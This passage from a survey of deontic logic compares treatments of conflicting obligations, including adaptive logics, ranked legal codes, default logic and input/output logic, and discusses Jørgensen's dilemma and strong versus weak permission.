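Van der Torre and Tan get the same effect by controlling the order of steps, as they did with gentle murder. In a derivation, we must join duties before weakening them. We can join O t and O(t → l) and then infer O l, but we can't weaken the promises about Jones to O(j ∨ q) and O(¬j ∨ q) and then join those. The drawback is that we can't always use a conclusion as a premise in further reasoning, which we routinely do in mathematics.

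Both proposals have trouble with commands that combine several requirements. Suppose one friend told you to meet Jones and visit Tom, and the other told you not to meet Jones but to hand over the letter if you visited Tom. The two commands are inconsistent as wholes, so neither proposal lets us combine their compatible parts. Horty suggested splitting such commands into their parts before looking for consistent sets, so that O l follows again.

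### Restricting inheritance

Goble's own systems keep inheritance but limit it to duties free of conflict. A proposition p is *conflicted* if O p and O¬p are both true. We may infer O q from O p only if p implies q and p is not conflicted. In a version that uses a suggestion of Straßer's, joining also applies only if neither duty is conflicted.

The promises about Jones conflict, so nothing further follows from them. The four premises don't include the assumption that the duties about Tom are free of conflict, so to derive O l we have to add that visiting Tom, the conditional about the letter, and doing both are all permitted. Most people would take this for granted, and Goble treats it as an unstated premise.

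That defence is less convincing for bundled duties. Suppose Roberts ought to pay federal taxes and register for national service, and also ought not to pay federal taxes but to volunteer with the homeless. It seems to follow that Roberts ought to register and ought to volunteer, since the conflict is only about taxes. In Goble's systems at least one of the two bundles must be conflicted as a whole, so we can't derive both conclusions, whatever we add about permissions. Goble also concedes that little recommends the restriction apart from its success.

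Giving up inheritance altogether is no better if we keep axiom K to derive the duty in the letter example. With K, O t and O(t → l) imply O l. But j is logically equivalent to ¬j → (j & q), so O j gives O(¬j → (j & q)), and K and O¬j then give O(j & q). This is a duty to meet Jones and rob a bank. Without inheritance, it doesn't imply a separate duty to rob a bank, but a duty to do both is hardly acceptable.

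### Changing negation

Paraconsistent logicians deny that a contradiction entails every sentence. In one system that Graham Priest favours, a sentence can be both true and false. If j is both true and false in every ideal world, Oj and O¬j are true, but Oq can still be false.

This change also affects the inference about the letter. Suppose t is both true and false in some ideal world, and l is only false there. Then ¬t is true in that world, and so is the material conditional t → l. So O t and O(t → l) can be true while O l is false. We can repair the inference with a stronger conditional that requires a real connection between its halves, or by adding that "you visit Tom" ought not to be both true and false. Smith's case is harder because its first premise contains "or", so we would have to argue that it means "if Smith doesn't fight, he serves".

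A different repair adds a second kind of negation, ∼p, meaning that p is not true at all. If Smith's second duty means O∼f, where f is "Smith fights", then the argument is valid. But if people can promise both p and ∼p, the explosion returns for those promises. A defender would have to explain why duties can conflict under the first kind of negation but not under the second.

### Suspending a rule only where a conflict occurs

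*Adaptive* logics turn Goble's unstated premises into revisable assumptions. We may join or weaken duties as in SDL, but we write down what must be free of conflict for the step to be safe. If we later derive a conflict there from the premises, we withdraw the step and everything that depends on it.

| Conclusion | Derived from | Must be free of conflict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(t & l) | O t and O(t → l) | t; t → l | kept |
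| O l | O(t & l) | t & l | kept |
| O(j & ¬j) | O j and O¬j | j; ¬j | withdrawn |
| O q | O(j & ¬j) | j & ¬j | withdrawn |

This gives the right answer without extra premises. A related system, which keeps inheritance and makes only joining provisional, also handles Roberts and the bundled commands about Jones and Tom. If no duties conflict, adaptive logics yield the same conclusions as SDL.

Goble still objects that adaptive logics treat conflicts as abnormal. Suppose we learn that you also promised *not* to hand over the letter. An adaptive logic then withdraws O l. On van Fraassen's account, O l remains alongside O¬l, and you have another conflict. Goble thinks van Fraassen's description is more natural, since conflicting duties are "a simple fact of life". For the same reason, Goble objects that adaptive logics infer from O t, by default, that you have no duty *not* to visit Tom.

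### Ranking the rules of a code

None of these logics helps you choose between your friends. Judges can't leave matters there, because they have to reach a verdict even when the law contradicts itself. Alchourrón and Makinson (1981), in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, a chapter of Hilpinen's collection, propose ranking the rules of a code by how secure they are. We can treat your four duties as a small code:

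| Rank | Rule |
|---|---|
| 1 (most secure) | Visit Tom. |
| 2 | Meet Jones. |
| 3 | If you visit Tom, hand over the letter. |
| 4 (least secure) | Don't meet Jones. |

A set of rules C is *more exposed* than a set B if, for every rule in B, C contains one that ranks lower. The code "delivers" a conclusion if some set of rules implies it and every set that implies the opposite is more exposed than that set.

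Alchourrón and Makinson give a quicker way to work out what a finite code delivers. They call a rule *normal* if every inconsistent set of rules in the code contains a rule that ranks below it, and they prove that the code delivers exactly what follows from its normal rules. In our code, every inconsistent set contains both rules about Jones. Rule 4 ranks below all the others, so rules 1, 2 and 3 are normal and rule 4 is not. Under the code, you must therefore visit Tom, meet Jones and hand over the letter.

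The ranking also determines what remains after a repeal. Suppose the lawmaker abolishes the duty to hand over the letter. That duty follows from rules 1 and 3 together and isn't a rule itself, so we have to drop one of the two. We also have to drop one of the rules about Jones, since an inconsistent code implies everything, including the duty we want to abolish. The largest sets of rules we can keep are {1, 2}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}. Without a ranking, we can't tell which set is now the law. With the ranking, it is {1, 2}, because the other three are more exposed.

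A judge only needs to compare the relevant rules in pairs and give reasons for each comparison, rather than rank the whole code at once. This is much easier than choosing between whole bodies of law. Alchourrón and Makinson were surprised to find that delivery and repeal have the same power for inconsistent codes. We can also get whatever a ranking delivers by repealing something and choosing one of the sets that remain, and the reverse holds as long as we repeal at least one thing.

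The method has a serious limitation. If we move the two rules about Tom to the bottom of the ranking, the conflict about Jones contains nothing that ranks below them. The rules about Tom are then no longer normal, and the duty to hand over the letter no longer follows from the code. Alchourrón and Makinson illustrate this with laws about pets in public places, which would lapse because of a contradiction in the much more important laws about people under arrest. They reply that a judge must first decide which rules are relevant to the case. That is sensible, but their theory doesn't define relevance.

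The mathematics also applies to ranked sentences that are not rules. Alchourrón and Makinson mention scientific theories, and a computer that has received inconsistent information about flights from Omsk to Tomsk. If you believe t and t → l and then discover that l is false, you have to give up one of the two beliefs, just as the lawmaker had to give up rule 1 or rule 3. According to its entry in the database PhilArchive, the paper contains the initial ideas for the theory of belief change that Alchourrón and Makinson developed with Peter Gärdenfors from 1985. That theory, known as AGM after their initials, is about how to give up a belief, or accept a new one, without losing more than necessary.

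### Duties that give way

Alchourrón and Makinson trace the idea of ranking duties to the moral philosopher W. D. Ross (not the Alf Ross of the letter paradox). In 1930 Ross described someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could help the victims of a serious accident by breaking the promise. Ross called both duties *prima facie*. The promise counts in favour of meeting the friend, but the duty to help outweighs it, so the person ought, all things considered, to help.

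If only prima facie duties can conflict, SDL may still be the right logic for what we ought to do all things considered. But we need to know how prima facie duties determine what we ought to do all things considered. The usual answer is that a prima facie duty holds all things considered if it outweighs every incompatible duty. This fails in Ruth Marcus's example of twins who are both in danger when you can save only one. Neither duty outweighs the other, so on this account you have no duty all things considered to save either twin and, as Goble points out, you may save neither. Most philosophers who reject genuine conflicts would say that you ought to save one twin or the other.

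Goble's survey describes a better method. We list the prima facie duties in order of priority and go down the list, keeping each duty that is consistent with those already kept. If the priorities allow more than one order, we try each. Our duties, all things considered, are whatever follows from every resulting set. For the twins, we keep the duty to save the first twin in one order and the duty to save the second in another, so we ought to save at least one of them.

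The method also handles the letter example. If your two promises about Jones are equally important, some orders keep j and others keep ¬j, but they all keep t and t → l. So you ought to hand over the letter, even if the duties about Tom have the lowest priority. This avoids the problem with the pets. But you have no all-things-considered duty to keep either promise about Jones. If you think you will owe one of your friends an apology, you have to explain it by the prima facie duty you didn't fulfil.

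### Duties as defaults

Horty has developed a similar idea using *default logic*, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980 for drawing conclusions from incomplete information. A default is a rule we apply unless something we accept blocks it. Given the default "Dogs bark", for example, we expect a particular dog to bark until we learn that it is a Basenji. Horty treats prima facie duties as defaults, and can rank them so that helping accident victims takes priority over keeping a trivial promise.

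Applying as many defaults as we consistently can gives an *extension*. Your four duties have two extensions, one in which you meet Jones and one in which you don't. You visit Tom and hand over the letter in both. We can define O p as true when p is in *some* extension, in which case both promises bind you and the conflict is real, as van Fraassen thought. We can instead require p to be in *every* extension, and then neither promise binds you all things considered. You ought to hand over the letter on either definition, so the choice between them depends on whether we think genuine conflicts exist.

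*A logic for default deontic reasoning*, the 2025 paper that rewrote Chisholm's story as one about a budget, chooses the first definition, arguing that requiring all extensions to agree would discard too many duties too early. Its main contribution is a proof system in which each line carries two lists: what the assumptions must imply for the norms used so far to apply, and what they must not imply. For example, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, the small leather boxes Jewish men wear for morning prayer, unless it is night. A proof that uses this rule records that the assumptions must imply that the person is male and praying, and must not imply that it is night. We can then check each line separately, without first constructing the extensions.

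If we write the rule about Tom's letter in the same way, it applies only when the assumptions imply that you visit Tom, not merely that you ought to. The duty to hand over the letter then follows from your going, which is factual detachment, whereas under the original test it followed from your duty to go. This makes sense for a rule about what to do once you arrive, but it is less useful if you are still at home and deciding whether to take the letter with you.

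## Can there be a logic of norms that are neither true nor false?

Van Fraassen derives duties from commands, Horty from defaults, and Alchourrón and Makinson from ranked rules. All three approaches start from a list of explicit rules, which raises a difficulty that is easy to miss when we think in terms of ideal worlds. An argument is valid if its conclusion can't be false when its premises are true. "Visit Tom" is neither true nor false, so it is hard to see how anything could follow from it.

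### Jørgensen's dilemma

The Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen raised this problem in the late 1930s. He also noticed that some arguments made up of commands look compelling, such as "Love your neighbour as yourself; love yourself; so love your neighbour." Either this isn't an argument, or logic is about more than truth. Alf Ross named the problem "Jørgensen's dilemma" in 1941, in the same work that contains the letter paradox. The dilemma also applies to statutes, promises and other norms.

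One solution is to replace truth with another property. In 1939 Hofstadter and McKinsey suggested satisfaction, where a command is satisfied if what it commands is the case. One command then follows from others if nobody can satisfy them without satisfying it too. This makes the argument about your neighbour valid, but it also makes Ross's "mail the letter or burn it" follow from "mail the letter", because anyone who mails the letter satisfies both. Ross proposed a different property, being in force. Nobody issued the order to mail or burn the letter, so by this standard we can doubt that it follows. But nobody separately issued "love your neighbour" either, so we still need to know which norms are in force besides those that someone issued.

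Jørgensen preferred to pair each command with a statement that is true or false, such as "someone commands that you visit Tom", and to apply logic to those statements.

### Norms and norm-propositions

The same sentence can often express either a norm or a statement about one. Hilpinen and McNamara, in the 2013 handbook edited by Gabbay and colleagues, give the example "The Florida Keys must be evacuated". County authorities who announce this before a hurricane are issuing an order, while a journalist who repeats it is reporting that the order exists, and that report may be false. Von Wright called such a report a norm-proposition.

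Norm-propositions have truth values, so ordinary logic applies to them. But Alchourrón and Bulygin pointed out that we can't simply reinterpret SDL as the logic of norm-propositions. If a careless lawmaker requires both p and ¬p, it is true that the law requires p and true that it requires ¬p. Axiom D therefore fails for norm-propositions, even if we accept it for the norms themselves.

*The Expressive Conception of Norms* (Alchourrón and Bulygin 1981), in Hilpinen's collection, contrasts two views of what a norm is. On the *hyletic* view, the sentence "There must be no fence" has a special kind of meaning, which includes the "must", and the norm is that meaning. An act of commanding has a norm as its content, just as an act of asserting has a proposition as its content. On the *expressive* view, the content is the ordinary proposition that there is no fence, which one person may assert and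 another may command. The norm is the act of commanding, and "must" only shows which act the speaker is performing.

On the hyletic view, norms can contradict or imply each other through their meanings, so there can be a logic of norms. On the expressive view, commanding p and commanding ¬p are two acts that can both happen. Acts don't contradict or imply each other, so there can only be a logic of norm-propositions. Alchourrón and Bulygin nevertheless concluded that both views allow the same distinctions, stated in different languages.

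In *Norms and Logic*, Bulygin later used this test to classify two legal philosophers, Ota Weinberger as hyletic and Hans Kelsen as expressive. But Guastini (2018) denies that the hyletic and expressive views are rival answers to a single problem, and Rodríguez, in *¿Sueñan las normas con ovejas eléctricas?*, finds a basic difficulty in the criterion that separates them.

### Rebuilding deontic logic from commands

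David Makinson complained in 1999 that deontic logicians accepted the distinction between norms and statements in their philosophy but ignored it in their formal work, where they put "not" in front of norms and assigned them truth values in possible worlds. He called rebuilding the subject without these habits a "fundamental problem". As he saw it, the task is to work out which norms are implicit in a code from those it contains explicitly, without relying on an existing deontic logic.

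This is fairly easy for unconditional commands. In *A Fundamental Problem of Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Hansen (2008) start from a set of propositions, each the content of a command, and define when the norm-proposition O p is true. Each definition below makes O p true in more cases than the one above it.

| O p is true if | What this adds |
|---|---|
| p is itself the content of a command | nothing beyond propositional logic |
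| p is equivalent to the content of a command | replacement of equivalent formulas |
| a single command implies p | inheritance |
| some commands together imply p | joining |
| p follows from the whole set, even if the set is empty | necessitation |

If the commands are consistent, the last definition gives exactly SDL, so we can keep every theorem of SDL without treating norms as true or false. The table also shows that the disputes about inheritance and joining concern which consequences of a code we should count as its requirements, a question the dilemma doesn't settle.

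Conditional norms are harder to handle. If we treat "if Jones does not help, he ought not to tell" as a command whose content is the material conditional ¬h → ¬t, we get the version of Chisholm's story in which O stands outside the conditional and this norm is redundant.

### The handbook and its new frameworks

The two-volume *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* collects several approaches to such problems. Its editors are Parent, van der Torre, Horty, Gabbay and van der Meyden, and the plan for it dates from a 2008 conference in Luxembourg. They wanted to cover the changes of the previous twenty years, which they attribute largely to contact with computer science, law and economics, and to correct the impression that deontic logic is only a collection of abstract systems with little motivation.

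The 2013 volume presents three new frameworks. Sven Ove Hansson's chapter replaces ideal worlds with preferences, often among smaller alternatives such as a person's options. One of his reasons is that each of us exists because of a long series of acts by our ancestors. If one of those acts was a breach of duty, some ideal worlds don't include you, so SDL gives you no duties. Lars Lindahl and Jan Odelstad study how legal systems connect grounds to consequences through intermediate concepts. Ownership, for instance, connects buying a house to many rights and duties. The third framework is input/output logic.

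*Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems Volume 2* (Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, 2021) includes adaptive logics as a further framework, along with chapters on ethics, law, language and game theory. The editors had meant the volume to be about applications but gave up that plan because several chapters were late. They note that the series still lacks a chapter on contrary-to-duty obligations and expect new editors to produce a third volume.

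### A code as a set of pairs

In *Input/Output Logics*, Makinson and van der Torre (2000) represent a code N as a set of pairs. The pair (a, x) means that x is required given a. Since ⊤ is a logical truth, (⊤, x) means that x is always required. The pairs themselves are not formulas, so they have no truth values and we can't negate them or connect them with "or".

Makinson and van der Torre describe logic as the "secretarial assistant" of the code. It prepares the facts before they go in and unpacks the requirements that come out. The simplest way to do this has three steps:

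1. Take the facts A and add everything that follows from them. The result is Cn(A).
2. Collect the requirement x of every norm (a, x) whose condition a is in Cn(A). The result is N(Cn(A)).
3. Add everything that follows from those requirements.

The result is *simple-minded output*, defined as out₁(N, A) = Cn(N(Cn(A))). No step carries the facts over into the output, so the principle O(p/p), which holds in all of Åqvist's systems, has no counterpart here.

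In the ranking semantics, "x is obligatory given a" means that the best a-worlds are x-worlds. Here it means we can detach x when a is the input. In their handbook chapter, Parent and van der Torre count this as an advantage because the account doesn't assume that anyone has well-defined preferences or seeks the best option. They argue that someone who accepts "if a, then x" and a, but refuses to infer x, hasn't understood "if".

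### Four kinds of output

Simple-minded output misses some conclusions we might want. Consider a library with five rules:

- Always carry your library card.
- If you carry your card, sign it.
- If you lose a book, pay for a new copy.
- If you damage a book, pay for a new copy.
- If you pay, collect a receipt.

Suppose the librarian knows only that you lost a book or damaged it. Under simple-minded output, you only have to carry your card. Neither "you lost it" nor "you damaged it" follows from the facts, so neither rule about paying applies.

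*Basic output* allows reasoning by cases. We take every complete description of the world that fits the facts, work out the output for each, and keep only what all the outputs share. You lost the book in some descriptions and damaged it in the others, but you must pay in all of them.

*Reusable output* adds the requirements to the facts, as if you had fulfilled them, and applies the code again until it yields nothing new. You must carry your card, so the rule about signing it applies too. *Basic reusable output* combines both ideas. It uses only the complete descriptions in which you fulfil every norm that applies to you.

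In symbols, the other three definitions are:

- out₂(N, A) = ⋂{Cn(N(V)) : A ⊆ V, V complete}
- out₃(N, A) = ⋂{Cn(N(B)) : A ⊆ B = Cn(B) ⊇ N(B)}
- out₄(N, A) = ⋂{Cn(N(V)) : A ⊆ V ⊇ N(V), V complete}

The sign ⋂ means we keep only what belongs to every set in the family. A set of formulas is complete if it is consistent and, for each formula, contains either it or its negation. The set of *all* formulas also counts as complete, so the definitions still work when the facts are inconsistent or no consistent set qualifies.

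Each operation also has a set of rules for deriving new pairs from those in the code. Parent, van der Torre and Sun (2015), in *Input/output logic*, give them as follows:

- **SI** (strengthening the input): from (a, x), infer (b, x) if b implies a.
- **WO** (weakening the output): from (a, x), infer (a, y) if x implies y.
- **AND**: from (a, x) and (a, y), infer (a, x & y).
- **OR**: from (a, x) and (b, x), infer (a ∨ b, x).
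- **CT** (cumulative transitivity): from (a, x) and (a & x, y), infer (a, y).

All four systems also contain the trivial pair (⊤, ⊤).

| Operation | Rules | What you must do if you lost or damaged a book |
|---|---|---|
| simple-minded (out₁) | SI, WO, AND | carry your card |
| basic (out₂) | SI, WO, AND, OR | carry your card; pay |
| reusable (out₃) | SI, WO, AND, CT | carry your card; sign it |
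| basic reusable (out₄) | SI, WO, AND, OR, CT | carry your card; sign it; pay; collect a receipt |

Only the last operation requires you to collect a receipt, because the derivation needs both OR and CT. OR combines the two rules about paying into "if you lose or damage a book, pay". SI turns "if you pay, collect a receipt" into "if you lose or damage a book and pay, collect a receipt". CT then gives "if you lose or damage a book, collect a receipt". For each of the four operations, its derivation rules derive (a, x) from a code exactly when x is in the code's output given a under that operation.

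### Which operation is right?

Basic reusable output gives the most complete answer in the library, but it can go wrong when somebody breaks a rule. Suppose that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming if he helps them, and ought to apologise if he does not help. If he does not apologise, basic reusable output requires him to tell them he is coming. It considers only descriptions in which Jones complies with every norm that applies, and in those descriptions he must be helping if he does not apologise. But he may be staying at home and failing to apologise.

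van der Torre and Hansen call this "ghostly contraposition", because it works as if we could turn a norm around and infer from a failure to do what it requires that its condition is false. They conclude that we seem to have to choose between reasoning by cases and reusing output.

Reasoning by cases has its own risks. Suppose the input contains only what we know, which is that the miners are in shaft A or shaft B. The code requires us to block A if they are in A and B if they are in B. Under basic output, we must block A or block B, the conclusion Kolodny and MacFarlane rejected. This doesn't follow under simple-minded or reusable output. So OR suits the library example, where both cases call for the same act, but is dangerous in the mine example, where they call for different acts.

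We could also let facts pass into the output by adding the pair (a, a) for every a. Makinson and van der Torre (2007), in *What is Input/Output Logic?*, show that if the system also allows reasoning by cases, CT follows from the other rules, so the two basic operations become one. The output is then whatever follows in classical logic from the facts together with the norms, read as material conditionals. This would bring back the trouble we had with those conditionals in Chisholm's story.

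### Chisholm's case and constrained output

The code in Chisholm's story has three norms: (⊤, h), always help; (h, t), if you help, tell; and (¬h, ¬t), if you don't help, don't tell. None of them follows from the other two under any of the four operations. Given no facts, reusable output yields h from the first norm and then t from the second, so Jones ought to help and to tell his neighbours he is coming.

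If we add the fact that Jones does not help, simple-minded output yields h and ¬t, so he ought to help without telling them, which is the pragmatic oddity. Reusable output is worse because it adds h to the fact ¬h. Everything follows from this contradiction, so all three norms apply. The output then contains both t and ¬t, and everything is obligatory.

Makinson and van der Torre considered dropping SI, so that "always help" would no longer apply once Jones has failed to help. They found this too drastic, since we normally want general rules to apply in particular circumstances. They instead borrowed a technique from the theory of belief change and remove just enough norms from the code. *Constrained output* works like this:

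1. Find all the subsets of the code whose output is consistent with the facts.
2. Keep only the maximal ones, to which we could not add another norm of the code without losing this consistency.
3. Compute the output of each maximal subset.

Every subset that includes (⊤, h) requires Jones to help, which is inconsistent with the fact that he doesn't. The other two norms together produce no such inconsistency, so the only maximal subset is {(h, t), (¬h, ¬t)}. Its output is ¬t and the logical consequences of ¬t, so Jones ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming.

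Given no facts, the output of the whole code is consistent, so we set nothing aside and still get h and t. We therefore use deontic detachment unless it conflicts with the facts, in which case we use factual detachment. Unlike the restricted rule in the ranking semantics, constrained output doesn't oblige Jones to stay at home. We can still identify his violation by comparing what he does with what the code requires given no facts.

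Constrained output also handles longer chains of norms. Suppose you ought to keep your promise, you ought to apologise if you break it, and you ought to be ashamed if you break it and don't apologise. If you have broken your promise and not apologised, constrained output requires only that you be ashamed.

### When several subsets remain

When there is more than one maximal subset, a *sceptical* approach accepts only the requirements that every subset yields, and a *credulous* approach accepts any requirement that at least one subset yields.

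The same method handles conflicts. In an example from the handbook, you have borrowed a book from a friend who stole it from the library. One norm requires you to return it to your friend and another to return it to the library, and you can't do both. We can add this impossibility to the consistency test. Each maximal subset then contains one of the two norms, so on the sceptical approach you ought to return the book either to your friend or to the library. If the norm about stolen books ranks higher, we keep only the subset that contains it, and you ought to return the book to the library.

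The sceptical approach can discard many obligations. Suppose that smokers must tell their doctor, people who tell their doctor must follow the doctor's advice, and people who follow the advice must not smoke. With reusable output, these norms require a smoker not to smoke, which is inconsistent with the facts. Removing any one of the three restores consistency, so there are three maximal subsets. The subset without the first norm yields no duties for the smoker, so the sceptical approach yields none either, not even the duty to tell the doctor. Makinson and van der Torre describe a code with this structure, which Makinson had called a Möbius strip, though they use it to make a technical point about the definition.

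### Does the wording of the code matter too much?

Makinson and van der Torre use a version of the cottage rules to raise several doubts about their own method. In this version, there must be no fence and no dog, but if there is a dog, there must be a fence and a warning sign. The owner has a dog.

If we write the ban as a single norm, (⊤, ¬(f ∨ d)), we have to set all of it aside. The output then requires a fence and a sign, which seems right. But if we write it as two norms, (⊤, ¬f) and (⊤, ¬d), we have to set aside only the ban on dogs. The ban on fences then conflicts with the rule for dog owners, and we get two maximal subsets. On the sceptical approach, having no fence is now enough for the owner to comply.

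Splitting the ban can also help. If the code contains only the ban, as a single norm, and no rule for dog owners, that norm drops out as soon as there is a dog, and the owner may also build a fence. If the ban is split into two norms, the ban on fences survives. One could require every code to be split into its smallest parts before applying the method, but that spoils the first example, and Makinson and van der Torre say this remedy "looks suspiciously like hacking". Alchourrón and Makinson's ranking of rules is also sensitive to how rules are divided, because it keeps or discards whole rules. A lawyer might not object to this sensitivity, since legislators choose how to divide a statute into clauses, but they rarely consider how the division affects the maximal consistent subsets.

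Another doubt is whether output should have to be consistent with the facts. Telling the owner not to have a dog is pointless if the dog is there to stay, but it is what we should say if the owner could still give it away. Makinson and van der Torre leave both options open and suspect that there may be no purely formal answer. Carmo and Jones's system and Gabbay's reactive models also depend on somebody deciding what is fixed.

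### Output without weakening

The gentle murderer raises a further problem. The code is (⊤, ¬k) and (k, k & g): don't kill your mother, but if you do, kill her gently. Given k, we set the first norm aside, and the output is k & g, which the handbook counts as the right result. But by WO, the output also contains k, so Smith ought to kill his mother. The system doesn't have O(p/p) as a general principle, but this norm, as worded, yields the instance of it that critics found hardest to accept.

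Audun Stolpe developed versions of simple-minded and reusable output without WO. A proposition is in the output only if it is equivalent to one of the requirements that apply or to a conjunction of several. Smith then has a duty to kill gently but no separate duty to kill, and a duty to mail a letter doesn't produce a duty to mail it or burn it. As in other systems without inheritance, we also lose harmless inferences, such as the one about returning the borrowed car. We can recover the original simple-minded output by adding all the logical consequences of Stolpe's version. Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre (2023) add reasoning by cases to a system without weakening, along with a consistency check for duties after a violation.

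### What pairs can't express

Because a norm (a, x) is not a formula, it can't be part of another norm. We can't write "it ought to be that smoking is permitted here", which von Wright's system of 1951 couldn't express either. Statutes also contain mixed rules such as "anyone who is obliged to pay tax must file a return", where the condition is itself an obligation. The nearest we can write is the pair (you pay tax, you file a return). With reusable output, this requires people who owe tax to file, but it also requires a return from someone who owes nothing and pays by mistake.

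Part of the reply is that the restriction applies to norms and not to norm-propositions. Van der Torre and Hansen define O(x/a) as true of a code if x is in its output given a. Norm-propositions of this kind are ordinary statements, so we can negate them and combine them with facts. Makinson and van der Torre use the same operations to define kinds of permission. They also suggest connecting several codes into a network, in which the output of one becomes the input of another. For example, one code could determine who owes tax and a second could say what such people must do. But they present such networks as a topic for research, and a network still gives no meaning to an O inside another O.

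Another reply is to translate the pairs into modal logic. For the two operations that reason by cases, we can write each norm (a, x) as the formula a → □x. Makinson and van der Torre proved that x is in the basic output exactly when two conditions hold:

- x follows from all the requirements in the code taken together.
- □x follows from the facts and the translated norms in a suitable modal logic.

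For basic reusable output, we need a modal logic that also includes □x → x. As a principle about duty, this would mean that nobody ever breaks an obligation. Here it lets us reuse output by treating a requirement as fulfilled and applying further norms. It also explains why unconstrained reusable output fails after a violation. If h is required but ¬h is a fact, the principle gives h, which contradicts ¬h.

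The translation doesn't tell us what a nested obligation means, even though the modal language lets us put one box inside another. The theorem covers only unnested conclusions of the form □x. For basic output, it holds for every modal logic between a weak version of K and the much stronger K45, and these logics have different rules for nested boxes. In K45, □x implies □□x, but in K it doesn't. Alexander Bochman went further and treated norms as formulas that are valid or invalid in a model. In his version of basic output, a norm (a, x) is valid if x is true in every world accessible from a world where a is true. This gives input/output logic a possible-worlds semantics, although Bochman meant it mainly for causal reasoning. It also gives norms something very like the truth values that Makinson wanted to avoid.

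The translation is also useful for computation. The handbook raises the question of whether it could carry over results about which problems an algorithm can decide. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) now offers a more direct route to computation through propositional logic.

### Changing the logic underneath

A related complaint is that the conditions and requirements are formulas of propositional logic, which can't express what an agent knows or brings about. To write "if you know that the child is in danger, see to it that someone helps", we need operators for knowledge and agency. Parent and van der Torre follow Makinson in holding that such additions should wait until we understand the simpler system. They list norms about knowledge among the challenges ahead. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) consider fifteen challenges for deontic logic with several agents, and agency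 is one of their central concepts.

A natural way to make these additions is to take the formulas from a richer language and use that language's own notion of consequence. This works because simple-minded output uses logic only to find the consequences of the facts and of the requirements. We can then write norms about knowledge, but we still can't say how new information should change a duty, as it does for the miners.

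Parent, Gabbay and van der Torre tested how much input/output logic depends on classical logic by building it on intuitionistic logic, in which "p or not p" is not a general law. In the classical version, basic output supports reasoning by cases (the rule OR) and is defined using complete descriptions, which contain each formula or its negation. But the proof that OR holds uses only one property of those descriptions, that if one contains "a or b", it contains a or contains b. Intuitionistic logic has sets of formulas with this property too, so they can serve in the proof even though many of them leave some formulas undecided.

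The same three logicians also proposed a geometrical view, which Farjami (2020) takes up algebraically in *Discursive Input/Output Logic*. We can picture propositions as points, with p below q if p implies q. The facts, taken together, are one point, and their consequences are all the points at or above it. Each norm is an arrow from its condition to its requirement. To find the simple-minded output, we follow every arrow that starts at or above the facts, then find the highest point at or below all the arrows' endpoints. The output is that point and everything above it.

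The picture makes SI easy to see, because if we learn more, we start from a lower point, and every arrow we could follow before is still available. It also shows why the method works without classical logic: it needs only an ordering in which any two points have a highest point below both. Farjami asks how to combine input/output logic with the conditionals of Hansson and Lewis. Parent's later translation between constrained output and Hansson's ranking partly answers this question.

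## Is permission more than the absence of a prohibition?

The pairs in an input/output code state what is required, but real codes also grant permissions, like the rule that a cottage by the sea may have a fence. SDL can't represent such a rule separately, because it defines P p as ¬O¬p, or "not forbidden".

In 1963 von Wright distinguished two senses of "permission". An act is *weakly* permitted if no norm forbids it, and *strongly* permitted if, in addition, some norm covers it. Sven Ove Hansson, in his survey of permission in the 2013 handbook edited by Gabbay and colleagues, divides strong permissions into explicit and implied ones. If a landowner tells you that you may use a private road, your permission is explicit. If a judge orders you to testify this afternoon, you have an implied permission to enter the courthouse. But if you may dive in the harbour only because no rule forbids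 it, your permission is tacit, which is another word for weak.

Strong permission has legal effects that the mere absence of a prohibition does not. If a country has no law on whether websites may store people's search data, storage is weakly permitted. If parliament then passes an act that allows websites to store the data for thirty days, storage for that period becomes strongly permitted. If a ministry later tried to ban it, a company could cite the act in its defence, provided that the act outranks the ministry's rule. In a country with a general ban on collecting personal data, the same act would create an exception to the ban.

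The legal philosopher Alf Ross thought that permissions only express the absence of an obligation. He had never heard of a law passed to declare that some new activity, such as listening to the wireless, was permitted. A legislator who sees no reason to interfere keeps quiet. Hansson agrees that this is usually true but points out that a legislator may want to establish a principle, such as freedom of expression, in an unregulated area such as new media.

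### Gaps in a code

Before the act, the code had a gap, since no norm required, forbade or granted the storage of search data. In SDL, "p is forbidden or permitted" is an instance of "q or not q", so SDL can't describe a case where p is neither.

The Stanford article restores the gap with an operator for "according to this code", written here as S. A gap is then ¬S O p & ¬S(P p & P¬p) & ¬S F p, meaning that it is not the case that according to the code p is obligatory, nor that according to the code it is optional, nor that according to the code it is forbidden. This is consistent with S(O p ∨ (P p & P¬p) ∨ F p), which means that according to the code, p has one of the three statuses. Similarly, according to a novel its hero was born on some day of the week, but there may be no particular day on which, according to the novel, the hero was born. We can also use the operator to express weak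 permission as ¬S F p and strong permission as S P p, while SDL still governs the formulas after S.

Von Wright (1967), in *Deontic Logics*, considered changing the logic itself by splitting the definition of P into two principles. He found the first, P p → ¬O¬p, very plausible, because without it the same thing could be both permitted and forbidden. He was much less sure of the second, ¬O¬p → P p, which makes everything permitted that is not forbidden. He named it after the legal maxim *nullum crimen sine lege*, "no crime without a law", and doubted that it is true just because of what the words mean. A logic without the second principle allows gaps, where something is neither permitted nor forbidden, but it has to state the laws for obligation and permission separately.

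Gustafsson (2020) gives a different reason for doubting the definition. If some act is morally permissible, there must be a moral law. But if there were no moral law, neither doing the act nor omitting it would be obligatory. So "permissible" can't just mean "not obligatory to omit". He thinks we might still be able to define obligation in terms of permissibility if we rule out moral dilemmas.

### "You may work or relax"

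A person who may work or relax may normally choose either, and philosophers call this *free choice permission*. The obvious principle for it is P(p ∨ q) → (P p & P q), but adding this principle to SDL has absurd results:

1. Suppose that P p is true: you may work.
2. By inheritance, a ban on "p or q" would also be a ban on p, because ¬(p ∨ q) implies ¬p. Since p is not forbidden, "p or q" is not forbidden either. So P(p ∨ q) is true: you may work or rob a bank.
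3. By the new principle, P q is true: you may rob a bank.

Therefore, if anything were permitted, everything would be. In SDL, logical truths are always permitted, so everything would be permitted, including contradictions. But by the necessitation rule, contradictions are always forbidden, so the extended system is inconsistent.

Giving up inheritance isn't enough to solve the problem. The formula p is equivalent to (p & q) ∨ (p & ¬q), so if equivalent formulas can replace each other, the free choice principle lets us infer P(p & q) from P p. In Hansson's example, permission to ask a stranger the way to the station would then imply permission to ask him and steal his wallet when he answers.

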